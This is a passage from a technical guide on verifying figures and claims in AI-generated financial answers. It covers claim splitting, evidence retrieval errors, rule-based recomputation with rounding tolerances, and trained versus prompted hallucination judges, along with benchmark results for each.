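FinGround matches claims with evidence using a model that reads a claim and a passage together and rates the fit. On 840 test pairs its F1 was 87.2%, compared with 70.1% for taking the top result of a keyword search. On pairs from a dataset it had not trained on, F1 fell to 84.1%. Even a perfect judge would give some wrong verdicts, because matching errors would give it the wrong passage to read.

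### When splitting helps

Splitting does not always improve the verdicts. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller checkers, at two to four times the cost. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models on short claims that came with their evidence. One model's F1 fell from 86.2% when it judged claims whole to 85.9% with the best splitting method, and a smaller model's fell from 87.6% to 83.5%. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), breaking numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made verification worse, mainly because some questions led the model away from the central fact.

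Akhter and colleagues offer an explanation. They split 399 complex claims into parts, and people selected the evidence for each part. Splitting helped when each part came with its own evidence, but when the model received the same block of evidence after every part, splitting did not help and often did harm. This suggests splitting long answers whose claims need different evidence, as Acme's revenue and debt do, and leaving a short claim whole if its evidence is already attached.

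*CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a long claim judged as a whole can pass because two well-supported parts outweigh a contradicted third. To prevent this, it uses a strict rule for combining the verdicts on each part. The whole claim is contradicted if any part is contradicted, and undecided if no part is contradicted but at least one is undecided.

The rule also increases false alarms. If a checker correctly passes each true part 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a true claim with four parts passes only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Akhter and colleagues found that undecided verdicts did less damage to the final verdict than wrong ones.

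### How the search for evidence goes wrong

Four failures produce verdicts that look normal in the output. In these examples, Acme's debt doubled in 2025, and its latest filing revised 2024 revenue from $840 million to $825 million.

| Failure | Statement in the answer | Verdict shown | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The split drops a condition | "Excluding acquisitions, revenue rose 7.5%", checked as "revenue rose 7.5%" against the original table | supported | unverifiable, since the table gives only total revenue |
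| The search misses the evidence | "Debt stayed stable", when the balance sheet is in the filing | unverifiable | contradicted |
| The evidence is out of date | "Revenue was $840 million in 2024", checked against the older filing | supported | contradicted by the latest filing |
| The checker treats missing evidence as support | "Debt stayed stable", checked against the income statement alone | supported | unverifiable |

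Dropping a condition from a claim can also make a correct answer look wrong. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger use the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." An older system extracts "France has a population of 64.5 million" as a separate claim. A source that includes the overseas departments would contradict it. *TriQua* keeps the date and the exclusion attached to the main fact as labelled qualifiers, so a checker can mark only the part that is wrong.

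A splitter may also change a claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that the altered claim can pass even though the answer is still wrong. If the splitter changed Acme's growth from 8.1% to the correct 7.5%, the claim would pass, but the user would still read 8.1%. Comparing each claim with its original sentence would catch this.

Even people miss existing evidence. Min and colleagues found that their annotators had rejected a correct statement that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia's page on the newspaper confirmed it, but Arbore's own page did not mention it. In a trial of FinGround, financial analysts found 27 hallucinations that the system had missed. In 56% of these, the claim was a calculation whose inputs were not in the retrieved evidence. The system should have labelled such claims unverifiable, because a program cannot recompute a margin without its inputs. An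 unverifiable label is more useful if the checker also lists where it searched, so that a person can see whether it included the balance sheet.

Revised figures also affect calculations. Acme's growth to $903 million is 7.5% when measured from the original $840 million, but 9.5% from the revised $825 million. When filings conflict, FinGround uses the most recent one and flags the conflict. Revised figures accounted for 31% of its false alarms. Using the most recent filing is a sensible default, but it gives the wrong result if the user asks what Acme originally reported, so a checker should store the filing date with each figure.

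Checkers tend to accept unsupported claims. On a test set labelled by people, Zheng and colleagues found that SAFE passed 65.6% of such claims, FActScore 47.4% and EAVer 35.9%. Claude Opus 4.8, working without search, passed 42.1%. These rates include errors from misread evidence as well as missing evidence. One safeguard against missing evidence is to require a passage or table cell for every "supported" verdict and to return "unverifiable" when the checker cannot supply one.

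The opposite mistake is to treat missing evidence as contradiction. If a film is missing from the list on an actor's page, that is some evidence that she was not in it, but the lack of a debt figure in Acme's income statement is no evidence that its debt changed.

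## Checking figures with rules and recomputation

Once a checker has found the evidence for a claim about a figure, a fixed program can often determine whether the claim is correct. Such a program, called a rule-based check, tests whether figures satisfy a stated relationship, such as revenue minus cost of sales equalling gross profit. Rule-based checks need very little computation and always give the same result for the same inputs.

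Checking a figure involves more than checking its arithmetic. *FinVerify* (2026) sorts 190 financial errors into five categories. In 76% of the errors, the figure was missing from the cited source or disagreed with it, and in 17% the metric or formula was wrong. Mistakes in arithmetic, sign, period and unit, which fell into the other three categories, made up the remaining 7%.

Small models make more calculation errors. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) examined wrong answers that models with eight or nine billion parameters gave consistently in eight further attempts. Depending on the model, 38–53% of these answers used the right inputs but reached the wrong value, and 11–12% had the wrong sign. A checker therefore needs to recompute figures as well as look them up.

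### Formats, units and lookups

A program has to read two numbers correctly before it can compare them. Accountants write a loss of $63 million as "(63)", and "$0.903 billion" is the same amount as "$903 million". The program converts such amounts to a standard form, and while doing so it can flag simple faults, such as a word in a column of figures or an amount without a unit.

The next step is to look for the figure in the source. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) tests this on FinanceBench, a 2023 set of questions about real filings. FinanceBench includes 2,400 answers from 16 model set-ups, and a person labelled each answer correct, incorrect or a refusal. The study uses the 1,617 answers that gave a figure, 31.2% of which were wrong. None of its checks uses a language model.

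| What the check flags | Answers flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure is not on the evidence page | 39.5% | 45.5% | 57.4% |
| Figure is nowhere in the filing | 4.1% | 27.3% | 3.6% |
| Figure is not on the page, and arithmetic on the page's numbers cannot produce it | 0.6% | 22.2% | 0.4% |
| A calculation in the answer is wrong | 1.4% | 90.9% | 4.0% |
| Figure has the wrong scale | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

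Searching the whole filing for a figure fails as a check because a wrong figure nearly always matches some number there by chance. The median filing contained 1,270 distinct numbers, compared with 69 for the median evidence page. Only 27.3% of the few flags raised were correct, which is worse than flagging answers at random.

Tesseract Academy published the study itself, with code that regenerates the results. The 57.4% result depends on the benchmark supplying the evidence page, which its creators had already identified as containing the answer. In practice, a checker would have to search for the page and would sometimes pick the wrong one.

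The page check also raises many false alarms. The published rates imply that it flagged about 31% of the correct answers, mostly because correct answers are often calculated figures that don't appear on any page. Withholding every flagged answer would raise the share of correct answers from 68.8% to 78.0%, but users would lose two answers in five. The trade-off is worse for a more accurate model. In a set-up where only 11% of answers were wrong, 21% of the flagged answers were wrong.

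Tesseract Academy tried to reduce the false alarms by excusing any figure that arithmetic on the page's numbers could produce. This excused 629 of the 638 flagged answers, probably because almost any figure can be produced this way. With 69 numbers there are 2,346 pairs, and adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing each pair gives more than 10,000 results. The study also reports that the excused answers were wrong more often than the rest, but only nine answers were not excused, which is too few to support the comparison. The lesson is to choose the formula before looking at the answer.

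Checking the calculations written out in an answer is much more precise. About 20 of 22 flags were right, so a system could reasonably block such answers automatically. But few answers contain an explicit miscalculation, so this check found only 4% of the errors.

### Sums, ratios and rounding

Acme's figures add up exactly, since 903 − 542 = 361. Published figures are often off by one or two because companies round each line separately. A check therefore needs a tolerance, the largest difference it still treats as agreement.

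XBRL International, which maintains the XBRL standard, used to ignore rounding in its calculation checks, which caused many false warnings. Its newer method treats each figure as a range. According to XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1*, a reported 12 could stand for any value between 11.5 and 12.5. A total is consistent if its range overlaps the range its components allow.

Acme's figures are rounded to the nearest million, so its reported revenue of $903 million could be anything from $902.5 million to $903.5 million, and its cost of sales of $542 million anything from $541.5 million to $542.5 million. Gross profit must then be between $360 million and $362 million. A reported gross profit of $360 million, $361 million or $362 million would pass, but $359 million would fail because the unrounded figure could be at most $359.5 million.

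Each extra line in a sum widens the range of rounding error that a check must allow. If a total has 20 components, all rounded to whole millions of dollars, it can be wrong by $10 million and still pass the check.

The same method works for growth. The lowest possible growth comes from the lowest 2025 revenue and the highest 2024 revenue, and the highest growth from the reverse:

lowest growth = 902.5 ÷ 840.5 − 1 = 7.38%

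highest growth = 903.5 ÷ 839.5 − 1 = 7.62%

The answer's 8.1% stands for 8.05% to 8.15%. The ranges don't overlap, so rounding cannot explain the difference and the claim is wrong. The gross margin fails too:

lowest margin = 360.5 ÷ 903.5 = 39.90%

highest margin = 361.5 ÷ 902.5 = 40.06%

The answer's 42.0% stands for 41.95% to 42.05%, well above anything the table allows.

XBRL US's *Calculated Ratio Consistency Checks* (2026), which took effect in June 2026, applies a similar test to US companies' filings by comparing reported ratios with the figures behind them. In its example, a company reports earnings of $1.25 per share, but its income of $123,000 divided by 100,000 shares gives $1.23. The rule allows an extra cent for rounding on per-share figures, but the company's reported figure still fails.

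Ranges become useless when the figures are small relative to the rounding. If profit rose from $1 million to $2 million, both rounded to the nearest million, growth could be anything from 0% (1.5 ÷ 1.5 − 1) to 400% (2.5 ÷ 0.5 − 1). Almost any claim about growth would pass, so the checker should mark the claim "unverifiable" unless it can find more precise figures.

The program also has to know how the company rounds. Some companies cut off the extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest unit, so a reported 903 could be any value from 903 up to just under 904.

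### Matching numbers written at different scales

A model may write 7.5% where the reference answer is 0.075. To grade such answers fairly, Wang counts an answer p as matching a reference g if

min over s of |p × s − g| ÷ max(|g|, ε) ≤ 0.02

where s can be 1, 100, 0.01, 1,000 or 0.001, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In words, the program rescales the answer in five ways and accepts it if any version is within 2% of the reference.

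For an answer of 7.5 and a reference of 0.075, the program multiplies 7.5 by 0.01 and gets an exact match. An answer of −7.5 always fails because all five scales are positive, so the rescaled answer stays negative and differs from the positive reference by more than 100% of the reference.

In FinQA, a set of questions about company reports, 58–61% of the answers that Wang graded correct matched the reference answer only after rescaling. Nearly all of these were answers to questions about a percentage or ratio, where the reference was a decimal. Tesseract Academy found that FinanceBench stores its reference answers in two places, and that 15 of 51 numerical answers differ between the two by a factor of exactly 100, as with 1.9% and 0.019.

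But the formula also accepts some wrong answers:

| Reference | Wrong answer that passes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| revenue of $903 million | revenue of $903,000 | 1,000 is an allowed scale |
| growth of 7.5% | growth of 0.075% | 100 is an allowed scale |
| revenue of $903 million | revenue of $890 million | the difference is 1.4% |

The last error could easily come from reading the wrong year at a company whose revenue barely changes.

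Wang found that 0.9–1.4% of FinQA answers, and 2.9–5.1% of answers on a second benchmark, TAT-QA, were matches that depended on the unit in the surrounding text. The numbers in these matches mostly differed by a factor of 1,000. Wang estimates that 4–6% of grades are wrong, with correct answers rejected as often as incorrect ones are accepted. That error rate is tolerable for comparing models on thousands of questions. A checker for individual claims should be stricter, allowing a factor of 100 only for percentages and a factor of 1,000 only if the unit is unclear.

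### Recomputing a derived figure

Margins and growth rates often appear nowhere in the source, so a program has to calculate them. FinGround, the system by Guo and colleagues that sorts financial claims into six types, does this in three steps, which they call formula reconstruction:

1. It identifies the formula that the claim implies, using a library of 47 templates. For Acme's gross margin this is gross profit ÷ revenue.
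2. It fetches the inputs from table cells, here 361 and 903.
3. It recomputes the figure and accepts the claim if the two agree within 0.5%. The result is 39.98%, so 42.0% fails.

The tolerance determines which slightly wrong answers a check accepts. The next table shows which answers with one decimal place four methods would accept for Acme, assuming FinGround's 0.5% is a relative difference. VeriFin, described below, allows a difference of half a unit in the last decimal place.

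| Method | Growth (7.50%) | Gross margin (39.98%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding ranges | 7.4% to 7.6% | 39.9% to 40.1% |
| VeriFin: half a unit in the last place | 7.5% | 40.0% |
| FinGround: within 0.5% | 7.5% | 39.8% to 40.1% |
| Wang: within 2% | 7.4% to 7.6% | 39.2% to 40.7% |

A relative tolerance allows larger absolute errors as the figure grows, and it can be too strict for small figures. If growth were 2.04%, an answer of 2.0% would be correctly rounded but would fail a 0.5% tolerance, because it is about 2% below the exact value. Rounding ranges avoid this because they depend on how precisely the company and the model stated their figures, so they suit company accounts best.

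Small errors are hard for FinGround as a whole to detect. On 50 claims whose figures were wrong by no more than 5%, its recall was 71.4%. Most of the misses were percentages within 0.3 points of the truth or amounts within 2%. Adding numerical thresholds caught 89% of such errors but raised the false positive rate by 8.3 percentage points. Hedged language, such as "approximately", accounted for about half of FinGround's false positives. "About $900 million" is a fair description of Acme's revenue, but a program that requires exactly 903 will reject it.

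Recomputation also depends on choosing the right formula. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, reduce the risk of error by choosing the formula without using the model's answer. A language model proposes the metric, period, unit and inputs from the question. A program then takes the values from the filing's XBRL tags and accepts a formula only from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions. If it cannot find a value or settle on one formula, it gives no verdict.

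Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to three sets of questions, and it never accepted an answer known to be wrong. The results for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six, also show the cost:

| Question set | Questions | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | 600 | 560 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
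| FinanceBench (part) | 67 | 34 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| TAT-DQA (part) | 403 | 282 | 0 | 28 | 80 |

GPT-5.5 got only three of the 600 XBRLFiling questions wrong. VeriFin rejected those three answers along with 37 correct ones, so more than 90% of its rejections were false alarms. In some cases, VeriFin had used the wrong period, such as checking a 2025 answer against 2026 figures. When a model is this accurate, an accepted answer is very likely right, but a rejected one is probably right too and should be checked again.

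XBRLFiling is also a favourable test for VeriFin, because Hall and colleagues built its questions from the calculation relationships that companies tag in their filings, which are one of VeriFin's sources of formulas. On the other two sets, which are closer to ordinary use, VeriFin gave no verdict on 20–30% of GPT-5.5's answers.

Some formulas are specific to one document. A loan agreement may require a company to keep its debt below a multiple of its earnings, and may define both terms in its own way. *FormaFin* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to turn such clauses into formulas, then used the formulas to check other models' answers to 2,527 questions. The check caught 95.6% of a leading commercial model's errors and at least 98% of open models' errors, but also flagged about 5% of correct answers.

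Most of those false alarms came from badly translated clauses. Keeping only the clauses for which two translating models provably produced the same formula cut false alarms to 0.8% or less and still covered 89% of the questions. Requiring two independent translations to agree looks like an easy safeguard to add to any system in which a model writes the formulas.

### Links between statements and between years

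The hardest rules connect figures from different statements or different years. Textbook versions of these equations leave out items that many real companies have:

| Basic relationship | What it may also need |
|---|---|
| Assets = liabilities + shareholders' equity | other owners' stakes in subsidiaries, and shares that the company may have to buy back |
| Change in cash = operating + investing + financing cash flow | the effect of exchange rates on foreign cash, and the cash flows of discontinued businesses if listed separately |
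| Net income on the income statement = net income on the cash flow statement | the same treatment of other owners' share of the profit in both places |
| Closing cash on the cash flow statement = cash on the balance sheet | restricted cash, if only the cash flow statement includes it |
| Change in retained earnings = net income − dividends | share repurchases, if the company deducts them from retained earnings |
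| This year's opening balance = last year's closing balance | any revision to last year's accounts |

Suppose Acme's operations brought in $90 million, and it spent $50 million on investments and $30 million repaying loans. The basic equation gives a $10 million increase in cash. If a stronger dollar also cut the value of Acme's foreign cash by $2 million, the balance sheet will show an increase of $8 million. A rule without the exchange-rate term would flag an error in correct accounts.

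XBRL US's *Element Values Are Equal* (2015) handles several of these extra terms. Each equation lists the figures that a filing must contain before the rule runs, and the program treats any other missing term as zero. This is sensible when a company has no such item, but it can cause a false alarm if the company reported the item under a different tag. The program compares figures at the coarser rounding, so $3 million to the nearest million agrees with $3.1 million.

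Incomplete data is the main weakness of these rules. Panda doubled the relationships in the *FinVerBench* rule program from 15 to 30, and the expanded program flagged every statement, whether altered or clean. One of the new rules expected spending on buildings and equipment to equal total investing cash flow. Investing cash flow also includes acquisitions and sales of investments, which were not in the extracted data, so the two sides could differ by more than 1,000% on clean accounts. A rule should run only if the program has every term in the equation.

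XBRL International similarly warns that its checks can raise false alarms when a filing contains only some of the needed figures, and recommends that regulators not reject reports for failing these checks. Its standard calculations don't compare one period with another, so checks between years need separate rules. If an opening balance doesn't match the previous closing balance, the program should first look for a revision.

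### Rules written by experts

Organizations can also write rules for their own documents. In *LAVA*, Shu, Wang and colleagues describe a system at BMO, a Canadian bank, that checks mortgage applications. They tested it on about 1,000 scanned documents, including payslips, tax forms and bank statements, using several dozen rules from the bank's experts.

For rules that involve arithmetic, a language model reads the document and writes a formula such as "100 + 200 + 300", which an ordinary calculator evaluates. A second model checks that the formula fits the rule and can send it back twice. Shu and colleagues measured how often the result differed from the experts' answer, with and without this arithmetic step:

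| Type of rule | Example | Wrong with calculator | Wrong without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding content | Does the tax form show a social insurance number? | 1% | 1% |
| Conditions | If this period's insurance deduction is blank, is the total for the year within the legal cap? | 3% | 3% |
| Several steps of logic | Does the pay period number fit the dates and the pay frequency? | 28% | 29% |
| Simple arithmetic | Does the closing balance equal the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals? | 5% | 10% |
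| Arithmetic with conditions | Does pay equal rate × hours, rounded to two decimal places? | 7% | 56% |

The arithmetic step halved the errors in simple arithmetic and helped far more with calculations that involve conditions. It barely affected the other three types of rule. More than a quarter of the results for multi-step rules were still wrong. All versions used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and the documents are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The large gap in the last row is still good evidence for leaving calculations to a calculator.

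A calculator does not help if the model gives it the wrong inputs. In one of the paper's examples, the deductions on a payslip add up to 7,733.44, but the payslip gives the total as 7,633.44. A faulty output changed one deduction from 660.50 to 560.50, which made the sum match and hid the error. Another output counted a subtotal as a separate payment and added a negative adjustment instead of subtracting it. Checking that every input appears in the document would catch the altered deduction, but not the double counting, which uses only numbers from the document. Catching that requires a rule about which rows belong in the sum.

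### What rules miss

A program tests only the relationships that someone has given it. Panda's original 15 rules missed almost half of the errors, mostly because no rule covered the altered figure. The program can't detect an error in such a figure, whether the error is 0.5% or 20%.

Rules and recomputation cannot check most claims that contain no figures. A program can test "debt stayed stable" once someone sets a limit on how much debt can change, but no accounting equation can show that margins improved because demand was strong.

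Figures can also be consistent with each other and still be false. Suppose a model reports that Acme had revenue of $930 million, cost of sales of $569 million and gross profit of $361 million. The arithmetic is correct even if two of the three figures are wrong. If the model labeled every amount as thousands instead of millions, all the sums and ratios would still hold. Checking each figure and its unit against Acme's filing exposes both errors.

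But a lookup will pass a figure that is wrong in the filing itself. To catch that error, a checker needs independent evidence, such as a later correction or the company's bank records.

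## Checking claims with a second model

Rules cannot test a claim about causes. Suppose the answering model also wrote that Acme's gross margin rose in 2025 because demand was strong. The margin did rise, from 39.0% to 40.0%, but in its filing Acme attributes the increase to lower freight costs. To catch this, a checker has to compare the meaning of the two sentences. The checker can use a model judge, a language model or trained classifier that decides whether evidence supports a claim.

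### Kinds of judge

The table gives invented examples of what six judges might return for this claim. The hardware is what Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) used to run a judge of each kind in *FinReflectKG*.

| Judge | Output for "margin rose because demand was strong" | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | supported 4%, neither 71%, contradicted 25% | Apple M4 Pro computer |
| Vectara's classifier | 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Apple M4 Pro computer |
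| Lynx | FAIL, with reasons | one NVIDIA T4 graphics processor |
| Span detector | marks "because demand was strong" | Apple M4 Pro computer |
| Embedding similarity | 0.8 | Apple M4 Pro computer |
| Prompted general model | 2 out of 5, with an explanation | model server |

An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. These outcomes correspond to the verdicts supported, contradicted and unverifiable. The classifier's training data consists of general sentence pairs rather than model errors. Entailment classifiers are small and fast, and are suited to checking a short claim against a short passage.

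Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, trained its classifier to tell hallucinated answers from correct ones. The classifier returns a single score, where 1 means the evidence fully supports the answer. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) gives the example of the answer "I am in California" with the evidence "I am in the United States". The answer scores 0.3 because it could be true but the evidence does not establish it.

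Vectara says the free version runs on a consumer graphics card, and that a desktop processor can handle about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in under 1.5 seconds. The free version works only in English and is built on a model trained mostly on short texts. A newer commercial version accepts longer texts and 11 languages. A classifier like this is useful for screening many answers quickly, but a single score for a long answer does not show which part is wrong.

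Lynx, made by Patronus AI, is a general language model with extra training on labelled answers. It takes a question, a document and an answer, then writes out its reasoning and a verdict of PASS or FAIL. It has 8 billion or 70 billion parameters and takes more compute to run than Vectara's classifier, but a person can read its reasoning. *HalluGuard* (2025) describes a similar model from IBM, Granite Guardian 3.3, which answers yes or no and gives an explanation only if the prompt requests one.

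A span detector marks which words in an answer are unsupported. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trained one on RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 answers in which people had marked the hallucinated passages. The detector takes the evidence, question and answer together and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. It then joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into spans.

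LettuceDetect's two versions have 150 million and 396 million parameters and process 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor. They suit long answers because they show the reader which words to check. Some other span detectors also rewrite the words they flag. LettuceDetect covered seven languages before *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) added Danish and Icelandic.

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The checker embeds the answer and every line of the source, then scores the answer by its similarity to the closest line. This takes little compute, but an answer can be similar to a line that contradicts it. A sentence about growth caused by strong demand is close to one about growth caused by freight costs, and "revenue was $930 million" is close to "revenue was $903 million". Embeddings are useful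 for finding the right passage or spotting an answer that has no related passage, but they are a poor way to check a figure.

A general model can be prompted to check an answer without special training. The prompt gives it the evidence, the question, the answer and a rating scale. Sardana's prompt uses a scale from 1 (no confidence in the answer) to 5 (extreme confidence), and the model must explain its rating before giving it. A program can then convert the rating to a score between 0 and 1 and flag low scores.

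A prompted judge can compare a footnote with a table, and a developer can replace the model whenever a better one appears. It is also usually the most expensive kind of checker, because a large model has to read the evidence and write an explanation for every check. Where cost matters, a small classifier could screen every claim and pass only the doubtful ones to the judge.

### Trained judges against prompted ones

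Two tests from 2025 support different conclusions. Kovács and Recski compared judges on RAGTruth, whose answers cover web questions, business reviews and news summaries. The scores below measure how well each judge detected whether a whole answer contained a hallucination.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 46.9% | 97.9% | 63.4% |
| LettuceDetect, larger version | 80.4% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
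| RAG-HAT, a Llama model trained for the task | 87.3% | 80.8% | 83.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo caught nearly every faulty answer, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. The small detector was far more precise, but when it had to locate the exact words, it marked only 54.0% of the unsupported text.

Sardana's test used six sets of questions, two of them about company filings. On both of those sets, a prompted GPT-4o mini and a commercial tool from Cleanlab, which combines self-assessment with repeated sampling, ranked above the specially trained judges. Cleanlab hosts the study's code, so its tool's ranking deserves some caution. This conflict of interest is less of a concern for GPT-4o mini's ranking.

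Training data probably explains the difference. LettuceDetect and RAG-HAT were trained on RAGTruth and tested on other answers from it, while many of the financial questions required calculation or several pieces of evidence. Sardana also warns that trained judges learn the mistakes of particular models, and later models may make different ones. The prompted judges in both tests are now old, so newer models may have shifted the rankings further in favour of prompted judges.

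### Ten-K questions with and without extracted facts

Kumar and colleagues built FinBench-QA-Hallucination to compare judges on company filings. It has 755 questions and answers about pages from the fiscal 2024 10-Ks of 57 large US companies. The answers are facts stated on the page and require no calculation.

Qwen3-235B, a language model, extracted facts from the pages as short records, such as Procter & Gamble's guidance of 4% for fiscal 2024. It then wrote questions and answers from each page and five to seven of that page's records. Kumar and colleagues deliberately left errors in the records to see how judges would handle them.

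To include more wrong answers, they chose 300 pages on which Qwen had rejected at least one of its own question-and-answer pairs in a filtering step. Nine AI researchers and engineers at their company then labelled the pairs, one person per pair, and judged 513 answers supported and 242 hallucinated.

Each judge evaluated every answer twice, once with the page alone and once with the page and the records. Kumar and colleagues calculated F1 for finding supported answers rather than errors. Because 68% of the answers are supported, a program that marks every answer as supported would score 0.81, so an F1 of 0.86 is only 0.05 above that baseline.

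The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more informative here, because it counts all four outcomes:

MCC = (errors caught × correct items passed − false alarms × errors missed) ÷ √(items flagged × items passed × all errors × all correct items)

In the ten-claim test from the first section, the detector caught three errors, missed one, raised two false alarms and passed four correct claims. Its MCC is (3 × 4 − 2 × 1) ÷ √(5 × 5 × 4 × 6), or 0.41. A perfect detector scores 1. A detector scores 0 if its flags are unrelated to the errors or, by convention, if it flags everything or nothing.

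| Judge | F1, page only | F1, with records | MCC, page only | MCC, with records | Fall in MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 0.863 | 0.818 | 0.505 | 0.205 | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.493 | 0.159 | 68% |
| Vectara's classifier | 0.848 | 0.810 | 0.435 | 0.242 | 44% |
| Lynx, 8 billion parameters | 0.831 | 0.809 | 0.374 | 0.185 | 51% |
| LettuceDetect | 0.827 | 0.809 | 0.343 | 0.054 | 84% |
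| Qwen embeddings | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.317 | 0.288 | 9% |
| Stella embeddings | 0.820 | 0.809 | 0.304 | 0.264 | 13% |
| Entailment classifier | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.177 | 0.117 | 34% |

With the records added, most F1 scores dropped to about what a program would get if it passed every answer. MCC fell by 44–84% for the prompted and trained judges, but by only 9% for the Qwen embeddings. It fell by 34% for the entailment classifier, whose MCC was already low. The classifier passed 98% of the answers, and it caught 13 of the 242 errors with the page alone and 4 with the records.

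The records changed the Qwen judge's verdicts on 113 answers, improving 20 verdicts and worsening 93. The most common fault was a record with the wrong period. Kumar and colleagues found that prompted judges tended to trust such records even when the page's text contradicted them.

The design probably made the effect stronger. Qwen could see these records when it wrote the answers, so a faulty record could lead to a wrong answer and then appear to confirm it. This can also happen in real systems that use the same extracted facts to write and check answers.

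Embeddings probably performed steadily because their score depends only on the closest line, which a few extra records often leave unchanged. But their MCC with the records was only 0.288, well below the Qwen judge's 0.505 with the page alone. Anyone using a prompted judge would do better to leave out automatically extracted facts, or check them against the page first, than to switch to embeddings.

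The clean scores need some caution too. Annotators rejected an answer if the record behind it was wrong, even if the page supported the answer, and a judge that sees only the page cannot detect a wrong record. Kumar and colleagues also report each judge's score at the cut-off that worked best on these same answers, so scores on new answers would probably be lower.

### A judge that shares the writer's style

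Qwen extracted the records, wrote the answers and served as a judge. Such a judge may favour wording it would have produced, or repeat the misreading that caused an error. To control for this, Kumar and colleagues gave the same prompt to GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, and added Stella as an alternative to the Qwen embeddings.

The two prompted judges had nearly equal MCCs when given only the page, at 0.505 and 0.493. Adding the records lowered GPT-OSS's MCC more than Qwen's, so reliance on structured input is not limited to Qwen. If familiarity helped the Qwen judge, the benefit was small.

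However, the control covers only the judging step. Qwen wrote every question and helped choose the pages, and its filter was more likely to keep pages with errors that Qwen could recognize. A fuller test would use answers from several models and have each judge assess all of them. Choosing a judge from a different developer than the answering model's is an easy precaution, though two models can still make the same mistake.

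### Finding the evidence in a long filing

A 10-K can run to hundreds of pages, while the evidence for a claim may be one row of a table. Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM*, created a benchmark to test how judges cope with this. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, describe how the cases were made:

1. Ji and colleagues took passages of about 500 tokens from four types of SEC filing: 10-Ks, reports of major events, fund summaries, and the proxy statements that shareholders receive before a vote.
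2. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote right and wrong answers to questions about the passages, and experts checked a subset.
3. Ji and colleagues surrounded each passage with text from real filings, making contexts of 2,000 to 30,000 tokens with the passage at the beginning, middle or end.

This design keeps the answer and its evidence fixed while the surrounding text changes. The judges became less accurate as the context grew, and models without special training had severe difficulty with long contexts. Further training on examples of this type substantially improved a seven-billion-parameter model.

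Moving the passage is a separate test of whether a judge's use of evidence depends on where the evidence appears in the text. In earlier work on question answering, models used evidence at the beginning and end of a long text better than evidence in the middle, though a replication in 2026 did not always find this pattern. Position could affect a judge differently, because the models in those studies had to write an answer, while a judge already has one to look for.

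The training gain may come partly from a flaw in the data. Chen and colleagues analysed 15,443 pairs of right and wrong answers from PHANTOM and found that the wrong ones were much longer, with a median of 67 words compared with 25. Flagging every answer over 55 words, without checking any of them against the filing, would catch about 75% of the errors and wrongly flag about 25% of the correct answers.

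A model trained on these examples may learn the same shortcut, which would fail on answers of ordinary length. But the shortcut does not explain the effect of context length, because the answers stay the same when the context grows.

Chen and colleagues did not find that effect in their own test. They generated new wrong answers to 454 PHANTOM questions, and their judge missed 19–24% of these answers whether the context was short or long. PHANTOM's own comparison is the better test of length because it varies the context length around the same question, while theirs compares different questions with different context lengths.

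The results by type of error are more useful. The judge missed 5.3% of invented or altered regulatory details and 6.8% of wrong numbers, but 38.2% of reasoning errors. It also missed 46.8% of the errors written in PHANTOM's original style, which tended to be long additions. For most types, the judge had more trouble catching answers that departed further from the correct one.

The simplest way to handle long filings is to retrieve the relevant passages first, so that the judge reads only a page or two. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a small model that splits a long text into parts, processes each part and combines the results. On the paper's own test set, this model beat judges based on large language models and ran much faster.

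### The same figure written another way

A judge's verdict can change when a claim expresses the same figure differently. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested this with claims from fact-checking websites and the evidence for each. They rewrote true claims in three ways that kept them true, then asked models to label them true or false. The table shows how often each model correctly answered "true".

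| Model | Original | In words: "twelve" for "12" | Rounded: "about 1,000" for "1,025" | Range: "between 20 and 30 percent" for "25 percent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| o3 | 75.8% | 77.5% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 80.3% | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.3% | 86.4% | 71.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning step | 82.7% | 79.8% | 60.7% | 43.9% |

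Writing a number in words made little difference. Rounding and ranges caused large falls for the last three models, but hardly affected GPT-5 and o3, which reason before answering. Differences of a few points mean little, because the columns cover different sets of claims. Not every claim could be rewritten in every way, so the original column covers 260 claims and the others between 170 and 213.

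Even on the original claims, GPT-5 rejected almost a quarter of the true ones, though it accepted only about 5% of the false ones.

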